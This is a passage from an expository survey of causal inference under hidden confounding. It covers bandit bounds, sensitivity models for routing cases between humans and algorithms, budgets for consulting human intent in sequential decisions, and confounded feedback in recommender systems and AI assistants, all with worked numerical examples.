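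Bareinboim and colleagues tested both situations in the clinic where age is the hidden factor. When treatment 1 was 30 percentage points worse than treatment 0, its cap was 0.30, below treatment 0's true recovery rate of 0.40, and UCB⁺ settled on the better treatment almost immediately. When the gap was 10 points, the cap was 0.50 and UCB⁺ did no better than ordinary learning. A learner that counted the 5,000 records as trial results did worst in both cases. About 1,000 of those records concern treatment 0, and none of those patients recovered, so the learner was unlikely to try it.

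Random recommendations, which work as an instrument, can give much tighter bounds. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's examples, one recommendation leads 80% of people to take option 1, and 90% of them win, so option 1 must average at least 0.72. The other recommendation leads 80% to take option 0, and half of them lose, so option 0 can average at most 0.60. The learner can therefore drop option 0 before the first round, and it had zero regret in the simulation.

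### Errors in the bounds

UCB⁺ treats the bounds as exact, but bounds estimated from a finite log can be wrong. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (Gong, You and Zhang, 2023) allows for an error of up to ε in each bound. Its learner drops an option only if the gap between the bounds is too large for such errors to explain. It then computes two scores for each remaining option and uses the lower one, as Cheung and Lyu's algorithm does. One score comes from the learner's own plays, and the other treats the estimated cap as roughly 1/ε² extra plays, or about 2,500 when ε = 0.02. The method can also tighten the bounds with outside knowledge, such as how common a genetic risk factor is in the population, even if nobody knows which patients have it.

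A cap is more dangerous if the learner serves different people from those in the log. Suppose a wins 60% of the time among the new people and b wins 30%. UCB⁺ caps a's score at 0.19, so it keeps playing b and loses an average of 0.30 per round indefinitely. Gong and colleagues' error margin protects against this only if ε, or the bounds themselves, also allow for the difference between the two populations.

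Cheung and Lyu show that past data can't help without a limit on the data's bias. Natural bounds are consistent with this result because the frequency of each choice supplies such a limit, provided the log and the learner concern the same population. For example, option a's randomised average can be at most nine percentage points above its recorded win rate, because only 10% of people avoided it.

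### Limiting the influence of hidden factors

When the natural bounds are too wide to be useful, a common next step is the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006. Take people with the same recorded features x. Let e(x) be the share who receive a treatment, and e(x,u) the chance for someone whose hidden facts are u. The model assumes that hidden facts can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ:

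1/Γ ≤ [e(x,u)/(1 − e(x,u))] / [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

With Γ = 1, hidden facts have no influence on the choice. If half of the patients with a given record receive treatment, Γ = 4 allows any one patient's chance of treatment to be between 20% and 80%. In the casinos, drink and lights determine the gambler's choice completely, so no finite Γ is correct.

Gao and Yin's *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (2023) uses this model to divide cases between people and an algorithm. Their system uses the log to learn a treatment policy for the algorithm and a router that assigns each case to a person or the algorithm based on the recorded features.

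To estimate how a policy would do, analysts often weight each person in the log by one divided by the chance of receiving the treatment that the person received. People who were unlikely to get it then count for more. If w̃ is the weight calculated from recorded features, the limit Γ implies that the true weight w satisfies

1 + (w̃ − 1)/Γ ≤ w ≤ 1 + Γ · (w̃ − 1).

When half the patients receive treatment, w̃ is 2, and Γ = 4 allows any true weight from 1.25 to 5. The system looks for the policy and router with the lowest cost under the least favourable weights in this range. It can find those weights easily by sorting people according to how much they add to the estimated cost, then giving the maximum weight to everyone above a cut-off and the minimum to everyone below it.

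The human side of the comparison needs no such weights. If people keep deciding as they did in the log, their recorded results show how they will do. With perfect knowledge, the router would send a case to a human whenever

E[cost under the human | x] + C(x) < E[cost under the algorithm | x],

where C(x) is the price of the human's time. In practice, the system compares the human's recorded cost with a pessimistic estimate for the algorithm.

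The router never overrides a choice the human has already made, so it misses gains that are possible under the intent-based rule. In the greedy casino, it could win at most 30% of the time, compared with 45% under that rule.

### A worked example of routing

Gao and Yin illustrate the method with patients who all have the same record but differ in one hidden fact. The outcomes are costs, so lower numbers are better. The physician can see the hidden fact and responds to it imperfectly, to a degree that the paper calls γ. With γ = 0.3, the figures are:

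| | Hidden factor present (half of patients) | Hidden factor absent (half of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if treated | −2 | 0 |
| Cost if untreated | 0 | −1 |
| Chance that the physician treats | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Treating everyone would give an average of (−2 + 0)/2 = −1.0, and treating nobody would give (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. The physician averages −1.6 for patients with the hidden factor (0.8 · −2) and −0.8 for the others (0.8 · −1), or −1.2 overall.

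In the log, 80% of treated patients have the hidden factor, so their average cost is −1.6. Among untreated patients, 80% lack it, and their average is −0.8. (The paper's formula for this figure has a sign error and would give −0.2.) An analyst who ignored hidden factors would conclude that treating everyone costs −1.6 on average and would replace the physician. That estimate must be too low, because even a doctor who always chose correctly would average −1.5.

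The physician's odds of treating are 4 for one group and 1/4 for the other, compared with 1 overall, so the correct Γ is 4. The least favourable weights are then 1.25 for treated patients with a cost of −2 and 5 for those with a cost of 0. The worst-case cost of treating everyone is

(0.8 · 1.25 · −2 + 0.2 · 5 · 0) / (0.8 · 1.25 + 0.2 · 5) = −2/2 = −1.0.

| Policy | Estimate from the log | True cost | Worst case at Γ = 4 |
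|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Treat nobody | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leave it to the physician | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The router correctly sends these patients to the physician. Reversing the weights gives a best case of −1.88 for treating everyone. The paper reports −4, which is impossible because no patient's cost is below −2. The mistake doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on the worst case.

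The conclusion depends on the choice of Γ. The worst-case loss from treating everyone is −1.6/(0.8 + 0.2 · Γ), which rises above the physician's −1.2 only when Γ is greater than about 2.7. An analyst who assumed Γ = 2 would get −1.33 and hand all the patients to the algorithm, and the average loss would worsen from −1.2 to −1.0.

Setting the limit Γ too high can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose the physician treats patients by coin flip, for an average loss of −0.75. Treating everyone would be better, at −1.0, and an estimate from the log would correctly show this. But with Γ = 4, the worst case for treating everyone is −0.4, which is worse than −0.75, so the router would leave the patients with the physician.

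### Tests of the human-algorithm team

Gao and Yin first tested the method on simulated patients. The hidden factor was whether the patient would do better with treatment, and the simulated humans leaned towards the better choice as strongly as a Γ of about 12 allows. When the assumed Γ was near this value, the humans and the algorithm together did better than the humans alone. An algorithm that used the same worst-case reasoning without human help almost never beat the humans. When the assumed Γ was far too low, the method had little advantage over methods that ignored hidden factors.

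They then used records of 10,459 credit applications and the stroke trial that researchers had also used to test bandits with non-compliance. The recorded features were real, but the decision-makers were again simulated, two with a Γ of about 1.1 and one with about 2.7. The team did best when the system assumed the correct limits. When the system assumed 2.7 for all three, the team benefited less but still beat the baseline policy of never treating (in the credit data, never approving a loan). A version of the router that could choose a specific person did significantly better than the others when the limits were correct, because it could send more cases to the best-informed decision-maker.

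Only one test used decisions by real people. Five annotators had labelled sentences from scientific papers as scientific or not, and Gao and Yin turned each label into an action with a simulated cost. They created the confounding themselves by deleting some of the best or worst outcomes from each group. The method performed best over a wide range of assumed limits.

These results show that the method works when people have useful hidden information and the assumed limit is about right. But in most of the tests, the researchers gave people that information and made them follow the sensitivity model exactly.

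### Where the limit could come from

Analysts cannot learn the correct Γ from the log, because it depends on facts that nobody recorded. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes a common workaround, which is to find the smallest Γ that would overturn the conclusion. In the worked example, this is about 2.7. The analyst can then ask doctors whether anything missing from the records could plausibly change the odds of treatment that much. This still requires judgement, but about one threshold rather than the value of Γ itself.

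Gao and Yin suggest using recorded features as a guide. An analyst could leave out age, for example, and see how much the predicted odds of treatment change. If they at most double, a Γ of 2 might seem reasonable for a hidden factor of similar importance. But in the worked example, this value would lead to the wrong decision. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) warn in *Hidden yet quantifiable* that the true strength of hidden confounding can differ arbitrarily from any such benchmark, even with unlimited data. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds the benchmark into the model, so that Γ expresses the strength of hidden confounding as a multiple of the measured confounding. The paper acknowledges that a researcher could abuse this by choosing weak features as the benchmark to make a fragile result look robust.

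A randomised trial provides firmer evidence. De Bartolomeis and colleagues calculate the range of treatment effects consistent with the log at each Γ and check whether the trial's result falls inside it. If it doesn't, that Γ is too small. In the worked example, treatment appears to lower the average cost by 0.8 in the log, while a trial would show a reduction of 0.5. With Gao and Yin's weights, this difference rules out any Γ below about 1.8.

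The test gives only a minimum for Γ, and here the true value is 4. It can also miss strong confounding, because the records of the first physician in Forney and Bareinboim's example matched the trial perfectly, so the test would not rule out even Γ = 1. The test also requires that, among patients with the same recorded features, treatment has the same average effect in the trial and the log, and that the log covers every kind of patient in the trial.

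Γ is unnecessary in the worked example if there is a trial of the right population. The trial would give −1.0 and −0.5 for the two treatments, and the physician's recorded −1.2 is better than both. But a trial is often much smaller than the log, or covers only some of the patients. In *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018) use a small experiment to correct a model trained on a large log, even if the two only partly overlap. They prove that, under certain conditions, the corrected estimates approach the truth as the data grow, and they demonstrate the method on data from a large educational experiment.

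### Taking a log to a new population

A clinic may also want to use logs from other hospitals whose patients or treatments differ from its own. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines several logs, each of which may match the new setting in only one respect.

Their simplest case has no hidden factors. In an invented example, frail patients at hospital 1 recover 30% of the time on drug A and 50% on drug B, while sturdy patients recover 80% of the time on A and 60% on B. A new clinic uses the same drugs, so these rates apply there too. But only 20% of hospital 1's patients are frail, and nobody knows the share at the new clinic. Hospital 2 uses different versions of the drugs but serves the same kind of population as the new clinic, and 70% of its patients are frail.

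At hospital 1, drug A looks better, with an overall recovery rate of 70% compared with 58%. Applying hospital 1's rates to hospital 2's mix of patients gives the forecast for the new clinic:

- drug A: 0.7 · 0.30 + 0.3 · 0.80 = 45%
- drug B: 0.7 · 0.50 + 0.3 · 0.60 = 53%

The new clinic should therefore prefer drug B, although neither log could have shown this alone.

Hidden confounding biases the recovery rates in hospital 1's log. Liao and colleagues correct them with extra recorded variables, such as instruments or *proxies*, which are imperfect measurements of the hidden factor. These variables give a system of equations whose solution is the average reward of each option in the new population. The learner estimates the solution from the logs, works out which values are consistent with the data, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those values. In the simplest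 class of models, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. The researchers' numerical experiments support the method.

Gao and Yin's worst case covers hidden confounding up to an assumed limit. The worst case here covers uncertainty from having too few records, and the method relies on the extra variables to remove the confounding. It also relies on knowing which features of each source match the new setting. If the new clinic's drugs actually differed from hospital 1's, the forecast of 53% for drug B could be wrong, and more records from either hospital would not reveal the error.

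## A sequence of decisions with a limit on consulting the human

In most of the cases so far, one decision doesn't affect the next. One gambler's winnings, for example, make no difference to the next gambler. But a doctor who treats the same patient for years also has to consider how today's treatment will affect the patient's health at the next visit. A system that takes over these decisions could ask for the doctor's intent at every visit, but this takes up the doctor's time, so it matters how much reward the system would lose by asking less often.

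### Adding intent to the state

The standard model of a sequence of decisions is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the learner sees a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The new state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The learner usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number such as 0.99, so later rewards count for less.

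Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, add unobserved confounders U_t, drawn afresh at every step. For a state S_t, an intent I_t and a final choice A_t, the model has three functions:

- the human's intent, I_t ← f_X(S_t, U_t)
- the reward, Y_t ← f_Y(S_t, A_t, U_t)
- the next state, S_{t+1} ← f_S(S_t, A_t, U_t)

Records of human decisions can therefore mislead a learner about both the reward of an action and the state it leads to.

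In their example, a physician sees a patient regularly, measures a steroid level (low or high) and decides whether to give a drug. The patient's mood and wealth also affect the outcome. The physician knows both, but the hospital's software does not, for privacy reasons. The physician gives the drug if an odd number of three things are true: the level is high, the mood is negative, and the patient is poor. This turns out to be a terrible rule. Averaging over mood and wealth, the chances of good health after a visit are:

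| Steroid level | Physician's choice | Either treatment, ignoring intent | Opposite of physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Software that ignores the physician can't improve today's outcome, because it has no information that favours either treatment. It can only steer the patient towards a low level at the next visit. A high level comes down 80% of the time with the drug and 30% without it, while a low level stays low 70% of the time with the drug and 90% without it. The software should therefore give the drug only when the level is high. In the long run, this gives good health after 54% of visits, compared with 52% for random treatment and 22% for the physician. Software that does the opposite of what the physician intends reaches 82%.

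To find the best policy in general, a planner treats the pair (state, intent) as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. The long-run value of taking action a in state s when the human intends i is

Q(s, i, a) = R(s, i, a) + γ · Σ_{s′,i′} P(s′, i′ | s, i, a) · max_{a′} Q(s′, i′, a′).

R is the intent-specific average reward in that state, and the sum covers each possible next state together with the intent the human will form there. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q. As in the one-step case, it can't do worse than the best policy that ignores intent.

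### Learning the values by interruption

A learner that doesn't know these averages can collect them by interrupting people before they act, as before. One algorithm that does this, Ctf-UCBVI, works in episodes of H decisions. Before each episode, it calculates an optimistic Q-value for every combination of state, intent and action, working backwards from the last decision. The values are optimistic because each includes a bonus for uncertainty, as in upper-confidence-bound learning. At each step, the algorithm observes the state and intent, takes the action with the highest optimistic value and records what follows, including the next intent.

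With K options and |S| states, the published bound on regret after T episodes is

C · H^{3/2} · √(|S| · K · T log T),

where C is a constant and the benchmark is the best policy that uses intent. The bound probably lacks a factor of √K. With one state and one decision per episode, the problem is an ordinary confounded bandit, for which the earlier guarantee grew with K√T, yet this one would grow only with √(KT). With two options, the difference is just a constant. A learner that ignores intent has no comparable guarantee, and in some problems it loses at least 0.08 per decision however long it runs.

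Old records speed up learning here too, because they show the outcomes when the final choice matches the intent. Zhang and Bareinboim gave one learner 5,000 observations of the physician. It settled on a good policy after two episodes, compared with 25 for a learner without those observations. Both reached an average reward of about 79, compared with 50 for a learner that ignored intent, 49 for random treatment and 19 for the physician. These averages are a few points below the long-run values implied by the tables, but the gaps between them are almost the same.

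### When hidden factors persist

The planner can ignore earlier visits only because the model draws new hidden factors at each visit. This assumption is unrealistic even in the physician example, where a coin flip decides at every visit whether the patient is wealthy or poor. It doesn't change the best decision there, because the opposite of the physician's choice is better for every combination of mood and wealth.

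Suppose instead that 20% of patients have a permanent, undiagnosed heart condition. At each visit, the physician intends to give a gentle drug with probability 0.8 if the patient has the condition and 0.2 otherwise. All patients do well 60% of the time on the gentle drug. On a strong drug, patients with the condition do well 30% of the time and the others 80% of the time. The gentle drug is therefore the better choice when a patient's chance of having the condition is above 40%.

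If the only evidence is that the physician intends the gentle drug today, the chance of the condition is 50%, so the system should give the gentle drug. But if the physician intended the strong drug at the three previous visits, each of those intents divides the odds of the condition by four, and today's multiplies them by four. The odds started at 1 to 4 and are now 1 to 64, so the strong drug is better. A policy that uses only today's state and intent would still give the gentle drug.

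The system then needs a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of the hidden factor, which it updates at every visit. After action a leads to state s′ and the human forms intent i′, the new belief in a hidden value u′ is proportional to

P(i′ | s′, u′) · Σ_u P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) · belief(u).

This turns the problem into a *partially observable* Markov decision process. Planning is much harder because beliefs vary continuously, and the formula requires knowing how the hidden factor behaves. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) studies the extreme case of "global confounders", which keep the same value throughout a sequence. Records alone are not enough to determine how such a factor affects the transitions between states, so the paper adapts a sensitivity framework instead.

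*Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2022) uses proxies for the hidden factors to learn policies from old records. These policies must keep track of both the human's past recommendations and the system's past actions, and the human must make a recommendation at every step.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that even when hidden factors are drawn afresh at each step, today's state and intent can be insufficient for choosing the best action if those factors also influence today's state. Suppose unrecorded stress raises a patient's blood pressure, a second hidden fact determines which drug will work, and the physician's intent depends on both. The system can use the previous reading and treatment to predict today's pressure. A reading higher than predicted suggests stress, which helps the system work out what the intent implies about the second fact. A system that uses intent should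 therefore keep data from the previous visit, which it wouldn't need if it ignored intent.

### A budget for questions

Zhang and Bareinboim set a budget δ, the largest share of the time that the system may ask for the human's intent. They call a system that works within this budget a hybrid agent. It decides whether to ask based on the state. If it asks, it chooses an action using both the state and the intent, and otherwise it uses the state alone.

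Their planner works with the discounted number of times, φ, that the system meets each combination of state, intent, action and mode (asking or not asking). It looks for the values of φ with the highest total reward,

Σ R(s, i, a) · φ(s, i, a, mode),

subject to equations that make the visits to each state consistent with the transition probabilities. Without a budget, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The budget adds another linear condition:

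Σ φ(s, i, a, asking) ≤ δ · Σ φ(s, i, a, mode).

Two further conditions prevent the planner from using information the system wouldn't have. When the system doesn't ask, its action can't depend on the intent, and its decision to ask can't depend on the answer it would get. Both conditions involve ratios of the unknown φ values, so the problem is no longer linear or convex, and solving it requires slower methods for optimising polynomials.

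The simulations use the physician example, with these total rewards:

| Policy | Budget for asking | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | – | 4,649 |
| Random treatment | 0 | 12,147 |
| Best autonomous policy | 0 | 12,162 |
| Mixed | 10% | 13,023 |
| Mixed | 50% | 15,580 |
| Mixed | 90% | 18,736 |
| Always consulted | 100% | 19,650 |

An autonomous policy that also tracked beliefs earned 12,164, almost the same as the simpler one. Tracking beliefs does not replace consulting the human when the hidden factors are new at every visit.

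The gain from asking is roughly proportional to the budget. A budget of 10% yields about 11% of the difference between the autonomous and the fully consulted policy, 50% yields 46%, and 90% yields 88%. This is because asking raises the chance of good health in the payoff table by 30 percentage points whether the steroid level is low or high, so it hardly matters when the system asks. The simulations are therefore a weak test of how well the planner chooses when to ask.

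The choice of when to ask could matter much more in other settings. Suppose 10% of visits are emergencies, in which knowing the physician's intent adds 0.30 to the expected reward, while at other visits it adds only 0.02. Asking at every visit gains an average of 0.048 per visit. If the physician can be asked at only 10% of visits, asking only in emergencies gains 0.030, or more than 60% of the possible benefit, while asking at random gains less than 0.005.

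With budgets of 10% and 30%, the simulated systems consulted the physician slightly too often, about 12% and 34% of the time. With budgets of 70% and 90%, they stayed slightly below the limit, at about 66% and 88%. One possible reason for these differences is that the budget applies to discounted time, in which later visits count for less.

If a hidden factor persists, the best times to consult the human also change. One early question about a permanent condition can improve every later decision, so a system might do best to ask often at first and then stop. The planner can't find such a schedule because it assumes that the current state and intent contain all the relevant information, and it decides whether to ask based only on the current state.

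### Reading from a diagram when to stop asking

A hospital might want to know, before it collects any data, whether consulting its physicians could help. Skalnes gives a test based on a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The first step is to split each decision into two nodes, the intent and the final choice. The intent keeps the arrows that led into the decision, and its only outgoing arrow goes to the final choice. The final choice takes over the arrows that led out of the decision. Splitting the decisions in the order they happen ensures that later intents respond to earlier final choices.

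The test then uses *d-separation*, a rule for determining from such a diagram which variables are independent. Knowing an intent doesn't help the system if what it already observes blocks every path between that intent and the reward, apart from the one through the final choice. In the physician example, mood influences both the intent and the patient's health, which leaves a path open. If the physician looked only at the steroid level, the remaining path would run through that level, which the software also sees, so asking would add nothing. Zhang and Bareinboim prove a matching result for whole sequences, showing that when no hidden factor influences the human's decisions, the best policy without the human does as well as the best policy with one, even if hidden factors persist from step to step.

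As with a single decision, an open path shows only that intent might be useful. In Schulte and Poupart's ice hockey example, the player's health leaves such a path open. But near the goal, the team scores a quarter of the time whether the coach orders every player to shoot or lets the players decide, because injured players never score and making them shoot loses no goals.

Testing the intents one at a time can also be misleading when there are several decisions. Suppose a patient has one of three equally likely infections, each of which needs a different antibiotic, and there are two visits. The physician always intends the right antibiotic, and one correct dose is enough for a cure. The system can ignore the physician's intent at one visit without lowering the cure rate, because following it at the other visit cures the patient. If the system ignores the intent at both visits, the cure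 rate falls from 100% to 67%, because it can try only two of the three antibiotics.

Skalnes shows another complication by extending the earlier car example so that the computer can override first the turn signal and then the steering wheel. If the computer changes the signal, that change can affect what the driver then intends to do at the wheel. The computer can still learn how well its own policy works, because it observes the intents that arise under that policy. But it cannot directly observe what the driver would have done at the wheel if it had left the signal alone. Skalnes leaves open how to estimate averages that depend on the intents the driver would have at both steps without interference.

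### Does software have intuition worth consulting?

Zhang and Bareinboim share the view that a human who knows something about the hidden factors should stay in the loop even after the system has finished learning. Much earlier research treated people as teachers whom the system no longer needed after training.

Schulte and Poupart object to applying the same reasoning to a program's own intentions. A program's interface defines its possible inputs, and these inputs cause its outputs, so a learner with access to the program can read the inputs directly. If the program intends action 1 because a sensor reads 7, a learner that knows the sensor reading gains nothing from also knowing the intent.

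This is correct and agrees with Zhang and Bareinboim's own theorem. If a program sees only the recorded state, and perhaps some random draws of its own, hidden factors don't directly affect its choices. Knowing its intent therefore can't improve on the best policy based on that state.

The objection depends on the learner and the decision-maker having the same inputs, which *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) calls *observation-equivalence*. Go is a safe case for learning from human experts, since both players see the whole board. Learning to drive from drone footage is less safe if the footage doesn't show the brake lights the drivers were reacting to. Schulte and Poupart warn that confounding can arise when the learner can't carry out the policy that produced the data.

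They also use hockey to show how such an error carries through a sequence of decisions. Suppose a coach wants to evaluate a policy of shooting half the time when near the goal, regardless of the player's health. A player who doesn't shoot has a 50% chance of keeping the puck near the goal and facing the same choice again. In the match data, half of all shots go in, so the coach would calculate the chance of eventually scoring as V = ½ · ½ + ½ · ½ · V, which gives 1/3. But the players in the data shot only when healthy. Under the new policy, only a quarter of shots would go in, so the true chance is 1/6.

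Consulting can therefore help when one party has information the other lacks, and either party could be a person or a machine. Wang and colleagues describe stock traders who take recommendations from programs that process far more data than a person can. A trader can use the recommendation as a clue to information they couldn't see, just as the hospital software uses the physician's intent. A program built by another company could also be worth consulting if it has sensors that the learner can't read.

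Having extra information is necessary but not sufficient. In a toy problem from Wang and colleagues, a hidden factor is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the adviser's choice matches it with probability 1 − ε. The best policy without advice earns 0.4, and the best policy with advice earns

|0.7 − ε| + |ε − 0.3|.

Advice raises the reward to 1.0 if the adviser's choice always matches the hidden factor (ε = 0) or never does (ε = 1), even though an adviser whose choice never matches would earn −0.6 alone. If ε = 0.5, the choice is unrelated to the hidden factor and the advice is worthless. The formula gives the same reward, exactly 0.4, for every ε from 0.3 to 0.7. An adviser whose choice matches the hidden factor 65% of the time (ε = 0.35) gives the system some information, but not enough to change what it should do, so consulting them would not raise the reward.

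All of these results compare the best possible policies. In theory, a program gains nothing from consulting a radiologist who sees the same scan. During training, though, the radiologist may read the scan better than the program does, so consulting can help until the program makes the best possible use of the scan. By contrast, the information the physician in the example has about a patient's mood remains useful for as long as the software can't observe it.

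## Recommender systems and AI assistants: hidden bias in user feedback

The clinics described so far measure whether a patient recovers, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. Recommender systems, which pick videos, products or advertisements for each user, often have no such outcome and instead treat clicks, likes or ratings as the reward. Developers train many AI assistants on similar feedback. Hidden factors can affect which option a person takes, and they can also make the feedback a poor measure of what the person values.

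### Confounded choices and distorted rewards

Suppose a video app offers short clips and lectures. Half its users are tired and about to watch a clip, while the other half are alert and about to watch a lecture. The app doesn't record who is tired. Everyone who finds a video worthwhile presses "like", but so do half the people who watch a clip without finding it worthwhile.

| | Tired, about to watch a clip | Alert, about to watch a lecture |
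|---|---|---|
| Would find a clip worthwhile | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Would find a lecture worthwhile | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Would like a clip | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Would like a lecture | 0.20 | 0.70 |

First suppose the app can observe whether people find a video worthwhile. In its records, lectures satisfied 70% of their viewers and clips 60%, but lectures did better because only alert people chose them. Showing lectures to everyone would satisfy only 45% of users, compared with 55% for clips. The intent-based rule corrects this mistake by comparing the two kinds of video within each column. It lets both groups watch what they intended to watch, which satisfies 65% of users.

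Now suppose the app records only likes. Clips get more likes in both columns, so the same rule shows clips to everyone. Compared with letting users choose, the like rate rises from 75% to 77.5%, but the share of satisfied users falls from 65% to 55%. Neither more data nor randomisation would help, because the app already has the correct average number of likes for each intent. The guarantee that the rule never does worse than people's own choices still holds, but only for likes.

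An engineer who knew how often people like clips they don't value could correct the bias. For example, if viewers like every clip they value and half of those they don't, a like rate of 0.75 means that half the viewers found the clip worthwhile, since 0.50 + 0.5 · 0.50 = 0.75. But the engineer has to learn how often this happens from outside the log, such as by surveying users the next day.

### How engineers can hide a recorded feature

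*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers at an advertising company can introduce confounding by training a model without a feature that the previous system used. This can happen even though a program made every past recommendation using recorded data.

An invented example with two advertisements follows their story. Half of a site's visitors are returning and half are new.

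| Click rate | Returning visitors | New visitors | All visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Ad B | 8% | 6% | 7% |

On Day 0, the system shows ads at random. The engineers train a model that doesn't use visitor type, and it correctly favours B. On Day 1, the system shows B to 95% of visitors and A to the rest, to keep exploring. The engineers then add visitor type to the model. On Day 2, 95% of returning visitors see A and 95% of new visitors see B, and the overall click rate rises from 6.95% to 7.85%.

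The engineers decide that the extra feature is not worth keeping, so they go back to the simpler model and train it on Day 2's log, using the same procedure that worked on Day 0. In that log, A has a click rate of 9.6% and B has 6.1%, because the system had shown A mostly to people who click more. On Day 3, the system therefore shows A to almost everyone, and the click rate falls to 6.05%.

Day 3's ads no longer depend on visitor type, so a model trained on that day's log is right again on Day 4. Merkov and colleagues found the same dip and recovery in a simulation with ten possible recommendations and 400,000 samples.

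Waiting does not always solve the problem. Suppose engineers run an A/B test, in which some users get a version with the extra feature and others get a version without it, and train both versions on the combined log. The simpler version then stays confounded for as long as the test runs, which makes the extra feature look more valuable than it is. Training each version on its own log fixes this but leaves each with less data.

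Confounding can also arise when one team models clicks, another models purchases after a click, and the system multiplies their predictions to choose a recommendation. If the teams use different features, a feature missing from one model can still influence the recommendation through the other.

In all these cases, the missing feature is still in the log. If x₁ stands for the features the engineers keep and x₂ for the one they drop, the correct click rate for option a is

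P(click | do(a), x₁) = Σ P(click | a, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | x₁),

where the sum covers the values of x₂. For ad A, this gives ½ · 10% + ½ · 2% = 6%. The engineers still have to fit the larger model, but they can do so offline and then look for the best policy that uses only the simpler features.

### Logs from algorithms that choose at random

An AI assistant's answer may depend on a whole conversation, which is much harder to adjust for than one feature. But assistants usually generate their answers partly at random. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, use this randomness to estimate how a feature of the content, such as factual detail, affects engagement. For each user, the log must include an item that the system could have shown but didn't, and the probability of showing that item relative to the one it did show.

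Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about homework and 1,000 ask about relationships. It gives factual answers to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The homework group continues the conversation 80% of the time after either kind of answer. The relationship group continues 30% of the time after a factual answer and 40% after another kind. In an ordinary log, 75% of people continue after factual answers and 44% after others. Factual answers seem to raise engagement by 31 percentage points, but on average they lower it by five.

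Now suppose the assistant independently drafts two answers to each question and shows the first. In about 180 conversations from each group, exactly one of the drafts is factual, and it is equally likely to be the first or the second. The analyst keeps only these conversations:

- The factual draft came first for 90 people with homework questions and 90 with relationship questions. Of these 180 people, 72 + 27 = 99 continue, or 55%.
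- The other draft came first for the same number of people in each group. Of these, 72 + 36 = 108 continue, or 60%.

The analyst can find the five-point reduction from this comparison without knowing what anyone asked. Logs of people's own choices would give only bounds on such an effect.

If the system instead picks two candidates first and then favours one of them, the analyst must divide each outcome by the probability of showing the candidate that was shown rather than the other. Athey and colleagues suggest calculating this from the probabilities that some language models output for their answers, even when the two answers come from separate requests to the model. But if those requests are independent, weights calculated this way would introduce bias, because each answer is equally likely to come first, however improbable its wording.

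The estimate applies to factual answers as the assistant writes them, and these may also be longer or less warm. Instructing the assistant to add facts while changing nothing else could therefore have a different effect. The method also still uses engagement as the outcome, so it does not correct a distorted reward.

### Learning from the ads that people clicked

Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification*, use known display probabilities to choose better recommendations. Their method has four steps:

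1. Keep only the displays that led to a click.
2. For each one, draw another ad using the probabilities that the old system had for that visitor.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the ads that visitors really saw from the drawn ones.
4. Show each new visitor the ad that the classifier considers most likely to be real.

If the classifier has all the relevant features, its ideal output for an ad is r/(1 + r), where r is the ad's click rate divided by the old system's average click rate in the same context. An ad with a click rate 50% above average therefore gets 0.6, whether the average is 0.1% or 10%. The classifier doesn't have to learn why some visitors click more than others. This helps because, as Gilotte and colleagues point out, click rates can vary a hundredfold with the context, while a good recommendation typically gets less than twice as many clicks as an average one.

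The method can also help when a feature is missing. In the Day 2 log above, with 1,000 visitors of each type, A received 96 clicks and B received 61. Drawing again for each of those 157 clicks would produce A about 97 times and B about 60 times, so B received slightly more clicks than expected. Because the draws account for the old system's tendency to show A to returning visitors, the classifier correctly favours B despite A's higher raw click rate.

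This method is not guaranteed to find the best single ad. With two ads, it in effect weights each type of visitor by the product of the ads' display probabilities, so people who almost always saw the same ad have little influence on the result. If the old system never varied its choice, the real and drawn ads are identical and the classifier learns nothing.

In 100 simulated environments with 500,000 records each, the new method achieved an average normalised click rate of 0.92. A direct model, which predicts clicks from the ad and the context, achieved 0.84, and a recent form of inverse propensity weighting achieved 0.96. With 10,000 records, the direct model achieved 0.76 and the new method 0.71.

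The researchers then tested the method on a live system that chooses the size of the product grid in banner ads, with several million clicked banners a day. They report clicks relative to those of the existing direct model.

| Model | Forecast from the log | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model, all features | 100% | 100% |
| Direct model, fewer features | 94% | 92–95% |
| New method, fewer features | 99% | 98–99% |
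| New method, all features | 101.5% | 100.4–100.5% |

The company wanted to use fewer features for privacy reasons. Dropping features reduced clicks by 5–8% with the direct model, but by only 1–2% with the new method. When both models had all the features, the new method gained only about half a percent over the direct model, so most of the direct model's loss probably came from confounding.

That half-percent gain was also much smaller than the estimate from the log. A policy trained directly with inverse propensity weighting performed worse than forecast too. The researchers suspect that one display slightly affects how the user responds to later ones, an effect that a bandit model ignores.

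### What a user's choices cannot reveal

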